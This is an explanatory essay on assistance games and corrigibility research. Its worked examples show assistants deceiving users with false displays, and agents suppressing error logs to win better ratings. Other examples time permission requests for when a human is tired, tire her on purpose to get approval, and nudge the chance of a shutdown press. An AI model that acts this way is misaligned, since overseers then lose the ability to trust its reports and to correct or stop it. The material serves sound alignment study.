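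Free information never hurts a single decision-maker, and the result extends this theorem to two players who share a goal. In games between rivals, information that everyone receives can leave everyone worse off. But "informative" here means informative to someone who knows the policy. Under this definition, an estimate displayed in code is exactly as informative as a plain one, even though it is useless to a human who doesn't have the key.

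### Finding out what she prefers

If the human's ordinary choices don't reveal her preferences, the assistant may have a reason to change the choices she sees.

In the paper's example, she has to run a job on one of two computers in a cluster. Some machines in the cluster are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs). The CPUs may be made by AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about whether a machine is GPU or CPU, and a little about whether it is AMD or Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, and it will later have to choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. Today both computers are CPU machines. If she sees this, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about whether she prefers GPUs or CPUs. But it can make one of the machines look like a GPU machine and watch which one she picks.

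Getting her favourite brand today is worth 1, and getting her favourite type of machine later is worth 10. If the assistant considers each preference equally likely, the honest display is worth 1 now and 5 later, since the assistant has to guess which type she prefers. The false display is worth 0.5 now, because she has an even chance of getting her favourite brand, and 10 later. The false display is therefore worth 10.5 in total and the honest one 6, so the assistant does better with the false display. This counts as interference at the policy level too.

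She could reveal her preference even if the display were honest. She and the assistant could have agreed that when both machines are CPU machines, she picks the first if she generally prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible, because she would have to ignore her actual preference between the two machines in front of her. They prove that in some games, under every optimal pair of policies, either the human departs from her immediate preferences in this way or the assistant interferes (Proposition 5.2). Letting the assistant send her messages doesn't help, because she is the one with information to convey. If both can send messages, interference is unnecessary (Theorem 5.3).

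Agreeing on a code in advance helps when a human and an assistant interact many times. In the repeated game that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study, the two learn faster if they share an encoding that links sequences of the human's actions to policies for the assistant. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their total shortfall over T rounds then grows like √T instead of T^(3/4), which over 10,000 rounds is 100 instead of 1,000. But the code only works if she follows it, and most people don't choose a machine in order to send a message.

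The false display comes closer to deception than anything else in the paper. In principle, the user could know that the assistant sometimes shows false displays and still be calibrated. If half of the displays that offer a GPU machine are genuine, her best move is still to choose by her real preference. But a user who doesn't know will believe that she ran her job on a GPU machine. By Carroll and colleagues' criteria for manipulation, the influence is covert, though it serves her.

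### Making the decision easier

The assistant may also hide information because the human decides better without it. This can happen even if neither of them has private information about the state of the world.

Suppose she is about to run a command and must choose between two flags, which are settings that change what the command does. The wrong flag is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show her the full manual, which lists the exact values, or a short summary that only identifies the better flag. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7.

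A perfect decision-maker would choose correctly with either. Emmons and colleagues assume instead that she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that she follows the same noisy choice rule as the human at the off switch, with β again measuring her reliability. At β = 1, she chooses correctly 98.2% of the time with the summary. With the manual, she chooses correctly 99.9% of the time if the better flag is worth 7, but only 73% of the time if it is worth 1. Her average reward is

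- with the summary: 4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93
- with the manual: ½ × 7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1) + ½ × e / (e + 1) ≈ 3.86

One might expect the summary to help careless people most, but in this example it helps only if β is above about 0.77:

| β | Average reward with the summary | Average reward with the manual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 3.26 |
| 0.77 | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.98 |

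A very unreliable human needs to know when the stakes are high, because she responds more to a difference of 7 than to a difference of 4. A reliable human already gets the high-stakes choices right, so she mostly learns from the manual when she can be careless. Emmons and colleagues prove in general that more information never hurts her when β is small enough, but that when β is large enough, it hurts her if she learns only how much better the best option is. They also prove that for every β, there is some game in which the assistant's best policy is to interfere (Proposition 6.3).

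In this example, the gain from the summary is at most about 0.09, but the loss from withholding the manual from an unreliable human can be about 0.34. An assistant that doesn't know the human's β therefore risks losing more by withholding the manual than by showing it.

Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length. The simulated human reads the manual perfectly and then makes mistakes because she has learned that the choice hardly matters. They leave testing whether real people behave like this to future work.

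If she takes what she sees at face value, the assistant has an incentive to exaggerate. If it could show her a false manual in which the better flag is always worth 7, she would choose correctly 99.9% of the time and average about 4.00, more than with the honest summary. The assistant gains only as long as she doesn't know about the exaggeration, because she would discount it if she did.

### Hiding products from a shopper

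Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which the assistant has to weigh what it knows against what the human knows. Each of five products has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the product's value is their sum. The human sees the first attribute of every product. The assistant sees the second attribute of some products and can't tell her about it, but it can hide products from her. She then picks among the remaining products by the attribute she sees, with Boltzmann noise.

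If the assistant hides a fixed number of products, it does best to hide those with the lowest second attributes, counting any it can't see as 0.5 (Proposition 7.2). The team ran 30,000 simulated games to estimate the payoffs in each setting. They varied the number of hidden products from 0 to 4, the assistant's private observations from 0 to 5, and β from 0.01 to 100.

With two private observations and β = 0.01, the assistant did best to hide four products, in effect choosing for her. It saw only two attributes and she saw five, but she was choosing almost at random. As β rose, hiding products did more harm, because she might have recognized a hidden product as good. When the assistant had no private observations, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. The best number to hide rose with the number of private observations, but only up to a point.

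The expected payoffs at the extremes follow exactly from the rules of the game:

| Products hidden | Human picks at random, assistant sees 2 | Human never errs, assistant sees 0 | Human never errs, assistant sees 2 | Human never errs, assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
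| 4 | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

A human who "never errs" here always picks the visible product with the highest first attribute. For such a human, an assistant with two observations gains only 0.02 by hiding one product and nothing by hiding two. An assistant that sees all five gains 0.08 by hiding two or three. If it could tell her all five numbers, and she picked the product with the highest sum, the payoff would be about 1.48. Hiding products is a crude way to communicate, and it captures a little over half of what the assistant could give her by telling her the numbers.

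### An assistant trained on ratings

These assistants hide things for the human's benefit, but an assistant trained to get good ratings can have a reason to hide its failures from her.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study RLHF with a human who sees only part of what the AI does. She compares two records of its behavior, forms a belief about what happened in each, and prefers the one in which she thinks things went better. The standard method assumes that she saw everything, so it learns to reward what looks good to her.

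In one of their examples, an agent has to install CUDA, and the human sees only the log. The agent can skip the installation, install with errors visible, or install with a command that suppresses error messages. If the log contains nothing about CUDA, she gives probability p to a hidden failure and 1 − p to the agent not having tried. To put numbers on this, suppose that an attempt succeeds half of the time, that success is worth 1 and failure −2, and that hiding a failure costs her another 1 because she finds out late:

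| What the agent does | True value | Value to a trusting rater (p = 0.3) | Value to a suspicious rater (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.9 | −2.7 |
| Installs with errors visible | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | −1 | 0.05 | −0.85 |

The trusting rater teaches the agent to hide errors, which is the worst of the three options for her. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent makes her overestimate its results more than the best policy would and gets better ratings. The suspicious rater teaches the agent to install with errors visible, although skipping would be better. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the agent gives up real value so that she doesn't underestimate its results. They prove that if the state fully determines what she sees, a policy that gets the highest possible ratings but isn't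 the best for her must show at least one of these faults compared with the best policy.

Emmons and colleagues also built an assistance game to resemble this example. The assistant installs CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half of the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she does nothing and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though this shows her its failures, because it gains nothing from her good opinion and needs her to make the right decision.

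An engineer can't get this behaviour simply by switching to the true reward, because the system has to learn that reward from the same human. Lang and colleagues therefore ask how much of it a learner could recover if it knew exactly what she saw and what she concluded from it. Even with that knowledge and unlimited comparisons, the learner may not be able to identify the true reward. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Her ratings therefore reveal only an average value for the two cases, and a learner could wrongly infer that she places a high value on successful installations with errors suppressed. An agent that maximized this inferred reward would suppress errors even though its model of her beliefs was correct.

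In other cases the ratings do determine the reward, and small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Lang and colleagues tested both kinds of case with a simulated human in four settings. Ordinary RLHF chose a suboptimal action in all four. A version that accounted for her limited view found the best action in three, though in one of these the ratings didn't determine the reward, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success to luck.

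Lang and colleagues also assume that the rater doesn't know the agent's policy. If she knew that it always hid its errors, she would read an empty log as a failure and give the trick its true value in the table above, −1. Companies that employ raters can't give them that knowledge, because the policy changes throughout training. Researchers have since reported similar behaviour in language models trained on human feedback.

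### When the human has little time

Most of these reasons to interfere disappear if the human and the assistant can talk freely. But the theorems assume that the channel can carry everything the sender has observed and that using it takes no time or effort. These assumptions fail when a person has ten minutes to review a day of an agent's work.

In the example with the two machines, the assistant could show the honest display and ask her, "Do you generally prefer GPU machines?" This is worth 11 points minus a penalty for the effort of answering, and the false display is worth 10.5. If the penalty is more than half a point, the assistant again does better by showing the false display. Raising the stakes of the later decision doesn't change this, because both methods reveal her preference. Emmons and colleagues accept that asking is reasonable when there is one decision, but say they have in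 mind assistants that face many, where repeated questions would be a burden.

The human also has to spend effort reading what the assistant tells her. In the product game, telling her all five numbers gains about 0.06 over silently hiding the two worst products, so hiding is better if the effort of reading the numbers outweighs that gain. The assistant could instead grey out the products it would have hidden and leave them on the screen, which takes less effort to read, gives her the same advice as hiding, and lets her overrule it. Similarly, it could mark incompatible versions of CUDA without removing them. In the proof of Theorem 4.5, the assistant sends everything it observes, but a label is enough in these examples.

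A label works only if the human can ignore the rest of what she sees. The theorems on communication assume she can discard whatever doesn't help her, but a Boltzmann-rational human can't. If she sees the manual next to the summary, she learns how little is at stake and makes more mistakes. So the assistant still has a reason to withhold the manual from her, even if it can communicate with her without limit.

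Disclosure can also waste time. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the meeting planning. If the report takes the whole hour, the adviser learns more about last week's work but is worse off, because no time is left to plan. An assistant that shows its user every log line may waste her time in the same way.

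Once her time counts, the definition of interference no longer covers many of these choices. An action interferes only if a more informative one would have the same effect on the world and the rewards, and a longer report that takes ten minutes of her time doesn't have the same effect. Choosing which three facts to put in a short summary may not count as interference, however much the choice influences her. If it doesn't, the theorems give no assurance about it either way.

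More communication never lowers the best payoff the human and the assistant can expect, since they can always leave it unused. It can still have unwelcome effects on the assistant's behaviour. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) find in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that adding a limited channel can make an assistant defer to the human less. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they withhold something and let them override it. For the programmer, this could be a line under the list of versions reading "6 incompatible versions hidden", with a button to show them. The line takes her a second to read and corrects her false belief that the other versions don't exist.

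## Choosing when to ask, and whether to ask at all

Each question an assistant asks takes some of the human's time, so one that serves her should sometimes not ask. It can also choose when to ask, and she may answer differently at nine in the morning than at the end of a long day.

### The price of a question

In the office example, where the assistant is 60% sure that the human wants the files shredded, a reliable answer raises the expected value from 2 to 6, so the answer is worth 4. The assistant should ask if the effort, interruption and delay the question causes her add up to less than 4. If the assistant were 90% sure, shredding would be worth 8 and an answer would raise that to 9, so the answer would be worth only 1.

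Take a plan that is worth S if she wants it and −S if she doesn't, and let p be the probability that she wants it. A reliable answer is then worth

S × min(p, 1 − p)

because it helps only when the assistant's best guess is wrong, and then it saves S. If a question costs 1 and S is 10, the assistant asks whenever p lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If S is 1,000, it asks unless it is more than 99.9% sure one way or the other. If S is 1, it never asks, since even at even odds the answer is worth only half a point.

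Answers from someone who makes mistakes are less useful, and sometimes useless. If her answers are wrong 20% of the time and the assistant is 90% sure that a plan is good, it is still 69% sure after she says no. It would go ahead whatever she said, so it has no reason to ask.

The theorem that favours waiting in the off-switch game assumes that the human can decide without spending any time or effort. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a 2022 essay by Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave, drops this assumption, because the human has to listen to each proposal and think about it while the assistant waits. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a couch cushion. The robot would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be practically useless.

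The best assistant therefore sometimes takes an action of uncertain value without first giving her the chance to stop it, though it still shuts off if she tells it to. Freedman and Gleave argue this informally, without quantifying the downsides. They are unsure whether to call such an assistant corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, but they think people might well prefer it to one that always asks.

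The penalty for asking also conflicts with one of the essay's remedies for human error. People misjudge long and complicated plans, so the essay suggests that the human might approve only plans in which the AI checks with her before each small step. She judges small steps better, but more steps mean more questions. If each question subtracts 0.1 points, a plan of 100 steps loses 10 points, which is all the shredding could have earned.

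In a comment on the essay, Gleave prefers an assistant that asks only when it is uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated. That condition is hard to meet. Suppose a good plan scores 10, a bad plan scores −10, and asking subtracts 1. If the assistant gives a plan a 95% chance of being good when the real chance is 70%, it estimates that an answer is worth only 0.5, so it goes ahead without asking and scores 4 on average. Asking would have scored 7 − 1 = 6. Because it doesn't ask, it also never hears the human say "no" to three such plans in ten, which could have shown it that it was overconfident.

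### Which questions are worth asking

In active preference learning, a robot chooses which questions to put to a person, often as pairs of options to compare. An obvious rule is to ask the question whose answer the robot is least able to predict. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2020), in *Asking Easy Questions*, object that this ignores how easily the person can answer. The robot may be unable to predict her choice only because the options look the same to her. They score questions by information gain instead:

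gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | θ)]

H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable something is, and θ again stands for what she wants. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about her answer, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what she wants. A person who answers by flipping a coin scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a person who agrees with everything scores 0 − 0 = 0.

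An informative answer can still be useless. The person above who errs 20% of the time gives the 90% sure assistant about 0.1 bits of information, but neither a "yes" nor a "no" would change what it does. Information gain also doesn't distinguish between wishes that matter for the assistant's plans and wishes that don't. Rohin Shah made this point on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL while explaining *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), on which he is first author. A household robot that only wants to learn its owner's reward function might ask when she likes to have dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. It would learn something about her reward function from all three answers. An assistant that also plans its own actions knows that the aliens probably aren't coming, so it can put off that question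 until they are on their way.

The paper compares assistance with a design that has two separate modules, one that works out what the human wants and another that acts on it. Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice while she is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, ask about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. The two-module design can't express this plan, because its acting module can't ask questions. An assistant can also learn without asking. If it sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie, it can get out the mixing bowl and the egg beater.

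A robot that plans around a later answer can also influence that answer. Alice might prefer soup, but she is less likely to say so once a pie crust is ready. A robot with a correct human model allows for this when it decides whether to start baking, because a "yes" to pie that results from the crust being ready is weak evidence of what she wanted for dinner. But a robot that needed her to say "yes" to pie would have a reason to make the crust first.

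### Evidence and permission

An assistant often needs the human's approval as well as her information. A coding agent may have to get a "yes" before it deletes a file, whatever it believes about her wishes. Her answer is then useful to the assistant as permission, even when it contains no information.

Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that a plan is good, and the plan is worth +10 if it is good and −10 if it isn't. When the human is fresh, she blocks every bad plan, but also 30% of the good ones, because she is cautious. When she is tired, she agrees to everything. The assistant knows all this and has to obey her answer. Asking when she is fresh is worth 0.8 × 10 × 0.7 = 5.6. Asking when she is tired is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the assistant waits until she is tired.

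If her answer were only evidence, the assistant would have no reason to do this. When she is tired, she is equally likely to say yes whether the plan is good or bad, so her "yes" leaves the probability that the plan is good at 80%. Similarly, a learner with a correct human model learned almost nothing from the answer to the leading question. The assistant could save her the trouble and act without asking.

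| Chance that the plan is good | Ask when fresh and obey | Ask when tired and obey | Ask when fresh and treat the answer as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 8 | 8 |

The last column matches the second at 80% and 90% because the assistant that must obey waits until the human is tired, and so overrules the refusal she would have given when fresh without ever disobeying her. An assistant that starts out giving the plan an 80% chance of being good still gives it 55% after a fresh "no", so it would overrule her if it were free to. The assistant that must obey prefers to ask her when she is tired if its starting estimate is above 10/13, or about 77%, which is the same threshold above which an assistant free to overrule her ignores a fresh refusal.

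If the 80% is accurate, the tired approval even serves her slightly better on average, as taping over the warning lamp did. Suppose instead that the true chance is 50%. Asking her when she is fresh is then worth 3.5 to the assistant, and asking her when she is tired is worth 0. By waiting until she is tired, the assistant expects to gain 0.4 but loses 3.5. Its model of how she answers was entirely correct, but it was wrong about the plan, and asking for approval is meant to catch such mistakes.

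Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a similar human in the off-switch game, who lets the plan go ahead with a fixed probability q, however good or bad it is. Waiting for her decision is worth q times the plan's expected value, which is never more than the expected value of the better option, acting or doing nothing. An assistant that can act alone therefore gains nothing by consulting her. If it needs her approval and expects the plan to be good, it does better the closer q is to 1.

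An assistant can also tire her. Suppose she carefully considers the first five requests of the day and agrees to everything after that. Each trivial question makes her 0.05 worse off, so five make her 0.25 worse off, but her tired "yes" is worth 0.4 more to the assistant than a fresh answer. By its own estimate, the assistant gains 0.15 by tiring her first. An assistant that gave the plan a 50% chance would ask the important question first.

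Uncertainty offers no such protection if the agent is rewarded for finishing tasks. When half of its plans are good, a rested human approves 35% of them and a tired one approves all of them. An agent that earns a point for every plan it carries out therefore earns the most by asking her when she is tired, however little it knows about what she wants.

### How people answer when someone keeps asking

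Real people fall somewhere between the fresh and the tired human. Some research on timing concerns only the burden a question puts on them. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a paper on when agents should seek clarification during long tasks, Adamczyk and Bailey showed in 2004 that the timing of an interruption affects how a task turns out, and Mark and colleagues measured in 2008 how hard it is for people to recover from a badly timed one. An assistant that shares the human's reward should consider the effects on both the task and the person, and it has no reason to hide that it does.

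Research on consent shows that people's answers also depend on how a request is presented. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarizes several older studies, which found that few people read or understand the permission screens that appear when they install software, that people habitually accept consent dialogs that look like familiar boilerplate, and that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design. An assistant that words its own requests could therefore get more approvals by making an unusual request look routine. It could do this with accurate wording, just as people chose differently after reading the two descriptions of a medical treatment that stated the same odds.

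*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide what to let their AI agents do. The practitioners said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. According to the study, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it shouldn't be treated as a sign of growing trust. A learner that counted every click as a considered "yes" would grow more confident while people's answers became less informative.

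Commercial agents make the problem worse by asking so often. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the five it examined rely heavily on users to approve actions. It warns that users may tire of these requests, which makes them more likely to ignore warnings or grant too much permission. Often the only alternative is to have a second language model review the actions, and users may have little or no control over that model.

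*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on users' files, and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, actions went through automatically, for instance because the user had switched on a mode that allows everything rather than answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. (Some reports fall into both groups.) For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. With so little information, even a fresh, attentive user can't tell a good plan from a bad one, so asking her at a better moment wouldn't help.

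These studies are about the people who answer, not the agents that ask. They show that an agent that needs approval could gain from how it words and times its requests, but not that any agent chooses its wording or timing for that reason. Designers can remove some of this opportunity. For instance, the prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describe the action without recommending that the user approve it.

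Questions also affect what the human believes about the machine. In an example from *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), a robot already knows where to stack the dishes but isn't sure how high to carry them. To find out, it shows a person several ways of carrying plates at different heights, without regard to where the plates end up. She concludes that it still doesn't know where dishes go. The paper proposes that the robot choose questions that also show her what it has learned. An assistant that wanted less supervision could use the same method to look more competent than it is, by asking only about small details.

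### Language-model agents that can ask

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory of when questions are worth asking to language models. It gives an agent a rule that weighs the expected gain from asking against the user's effort. The researchers tested the rule on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the effort per question was high.

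*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) builds on assistance games to describe an agent that compares the value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, with the value of acting. On a benchmark called ADAPT, the agent satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences without training for the task. A model trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The agent also did around 6% better than one that always asked. In theory, answers can't hurt a single decision-maker who uses them correctly if asking carries no penalty, so this last result suggests that language models don't always use answers well.

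These experiments measure how well a model applies the engineers' rule for when to ask. A model that follows the rule perfectly will ask fewer pointless questions, but the rule can also lead it to ask the tired human. If her answer counts as permission and the model overestimates how good the plan is, calculating more accurately makes it better at picking a moment when she is likely to say "yes".

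*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers an agent with several tasks and one human to help with all of them. If the agent searches for a missing fact itself on one task, it saves her attention for the others. But asking immediately becomes more attractive if the agent has other work it can do while it waits for her reply. The agent is then managing her attention across all its tasks, which is useful to her but also means that the agent decides which tasks get her limited attention.

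Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training a model to produce single replies that people rate highly discourages clarifying questions, because a question on its own looks unhelpful. They argue that an assistance game instead rewards a question for the better outcome it makes possible later. An earlier experiment supports the second claim. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2020) trained agents alongside a partner who knew the task, and the agents learned to seek information and ask questions without demonstrations. People who worked with such an agent did significantly better than people who worked alone.

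Permission systems can create a different incentive. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that current coding agents are designed to look for another way to reach their goal after the user refuses a request. If she refused because the command was risky, she may want a safer route. If she refused because she didn't want the result, the agent has learned nothing from her "no", and she will have to refuse again, perhaps less attentively. An assistant that treats the refusal as evidence would first have to work out which reason she had, and asking her is probably worthwhile.

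## Making a shutdown request less likely

An assistant that has to obey a refusal gains by asking when a refusal is unlikely. Similarly, an assistant can obey every shutdown request and still arrange things so that it receives few. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. To misbehave, the AI has to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Seizing the detonator disables it, while influencing the person leaves it working but makes the person less likely to use it.

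Engineers can check for a disabled switch by pressing it and seeing whether the machine stops, but this test can't show whether the person would have pressed it when she needed to.

### One goal before the press and another after it

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent whose goal includes how to respond to a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent scores outcomes by its normal goal, U_N, unless the programmers press the button. After a press, it uses a shutdown goal, U_S, which gives c points if the agent shuts down and fewer if it doesn't.

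A value learner treats a press of the shutdown button as evidence about one fixed reward function, whereas this agent switches to a different goal in response. Arbital's online reference article *Utility indifference* nevertheless describes this arrangement as the most basic form of value learning from observation, because a single observation determines which of two goals the agent pursues.

The difficulty lies in choosing c. Suppose that uninterrupted work is worth 10 to the agent and that the programmers will press the button with probability 0.3. At a price of 1 point, the agent could send them a soothing report that lowers this probability to 0.1. Its two options are worth

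- without the report: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3c
- with the report: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c

The agent sends the report if c is below 5.5. With the same loss to its normal goal, it could instead alarm the programmers and raise the probability of a press to 0.5, which is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5c. It does this if c is above 12.5. Soares and colleagues prove that, for any action that lowers the chance of a press but sets back the normal goal, a small enough c makes the agent take it, and that a large enough c does the same for any action that raises the chance. They consider the second case potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get somebody to press it.

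In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) defends AI that seeks its own shutdown and argues that this worry is not so serious, because an AI with access to the button can simply press it.

Any c between 5.5 and 12.5 removes both incentives in this example, but the range depends on how many points the agent loses by influencing the human. If sending either the soothing or the alarming report loses the agent 0.1 points, the range shrinks to between 9.55 and 10.25. Only c = 10, the value of uninterrupted work, removes both incentives whatever the size of the loss. But that value changes while the agent runs. If the agent wins a lottery that makes its work worth 100, it has an incentive to prevent a shutdown worth 10.

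Designers might instead add a penalty for deceiving the programmers. Soares and colleagues advise against this, because the agent would still gain by changing the programmers' minds and so would search for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. They argue that a system that runs such a search is badly designed even if the search fails. They would rather build an agent with no incentive to change the programmers' minds.

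### Paying the agent for being interrupted

Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed, adjusts the reward for shutdown so that it always matches what the agent would otherwise expect. After a press, the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

The correction adds the utility the agent expected from its normal work and subtracts the utility it expected from shutting down. The agent then expects E[U_N | no press, a] whether or not anyone presses, so the chance of a press doesn't affect its expected utility. Sending the soothing report would give it 9 instead of 10, so it doesn't send the report, however much that would reduce the chance of a press. If it wins the lottery, the correction rises too. The agent still shuts down when somebody presses, because the correction is already fixed by then and can't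 affect which final action scores best under U_S.

The method resembles Armstrong and colleagues' correction for making a riggable learning process unriggable, and it too has odd side effects. An indifferent agent plans exactly as if it believed that nobody will press the button. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machines halt safely on a shutdown command, but it won't spend any effort on this. Any harm the machines would do after a press lowers E[U_S | press, a], but the correction adds the same amount back. The agent therefore chooses a first action that is even slightly better for its normal goal over one that would make a later shutdown much safer.

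The agent may also still have a reason to influence who presses the button and when. Soares and colleagues give it a normal goal that scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so it expects 10 and builds the arm. It behaves as if arranging to press the button after bad news could prevent the bad news.

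The same incentive can lead the agent to influence people. Suppose the programmers tend to press the button when the agent gets something it considers very good. The agent wants to keep those outcomes in the "no press" case, so it gains by changing the programmers until they stop reacting that way. An agent that can't reach the button might commit itself to doing damage whenever events disappoint it, so that somebody shuts it down. Soares and colleagues suggest that reasoning with counterfactuals instead of conditional probabilities might fix this. They think the agent's neglect of the shutdown machinery will be harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself.

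Indifference also gives the agent no reason to keep people informed. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe an operator who wants a system to shut down half of the time. She always asks when she wants this, unless the system has manipulated her, in which case she may not ask. The system scores slightly higher on its normal goal if it manipulates her, so an indifferent system does so and then obeys whatever she says. Her expected value is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system had shut down immediately. The system doesn't manipulate her in order to prevent the request, but it has no reason to avoid that side effect.

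### An off-switch game with private information

The basic off-switch game, where the assistant shares the human's goal, assumes that she knows everything the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues keep the same moves but let each side see only part of the situation. In their version, the human is perfectly rational, answering takes her no effort, and both sides know the rules.

In their File Deletion Game, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

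| Her system | Legacy code, made for 1.0 | Modern code, made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a user on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and stops it. A user on version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. Their payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4, the most they can get without communicating. The user behaves as before. The gain comes entirely from running legacy code on version 1.0, which she would have stopped because she couldn't tell it from code that would crash her computer. The assistant bypasses the switch because it can foresee that she would make the wrong decision, even though she reasons perfectly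 from what she knows.

If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could always wait and they would earn (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. More generally, if the assistant can send the human everything it observes, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits.

The same holds if the assistant's observations are redundant, meaning they would tell the human nothing about the situation beyond what she already sees. She can then make any decision that the two could have made together, so waiting loses nothing. If her observations are the redundant ones, the assistant never needs to wait. In both cases, the side that decides must know at least as much as the other, but it doesn't have to know everything. The basic off-switch game is the special case in which the assistant has no information of its own and the human also knows her preferences.

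### More information and less waiting

Garber and colleagues show that giving the human or the assistant more information never lowers their best joint payoff, but it can either increase or decrease how much the assistant should wait. So the pattern these two extremes suggest, that the assistant should wait more as the human learns more or as the assistant learns less, does not always hold.

In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the user has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely:

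| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that she sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2. She stops everything on a version that begins with 1, where allowing everything would give an average payoff of −3/4, and allows everything on 2.0. The assistant does best by waiting with both types of code, and the payoff is (3 + 3) / 6 = 1.

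If she can now see the full version number, she can allow code on 1.1 and still stop it on 1.0. This is ideal for code B but the wrong way round for code A, where she would stop the run worth +1 and allow the one worth −2. Over the three versions, waiting with code A gives a total of −2 + 3 = 1, while running it without asking gives 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking and waits only with code B. The payoff rises to (2 + 6) / 6 = 4/3, and the assistant waits half as often as it did when she knew less.

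Having less information can also make an assistant wait for approval less often. In another example from the paper, a programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and her code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs. An attempt to fix them all is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert, respectively. An assistant that sees how many bugs there are fixes them unasked only if there are many, when both novices and experts benefit, and earns 11/6 on average. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it fixes the bugs unasked in both cases and earns 5/3 on average. An expert with some bugs then gets a repair she would have refused.

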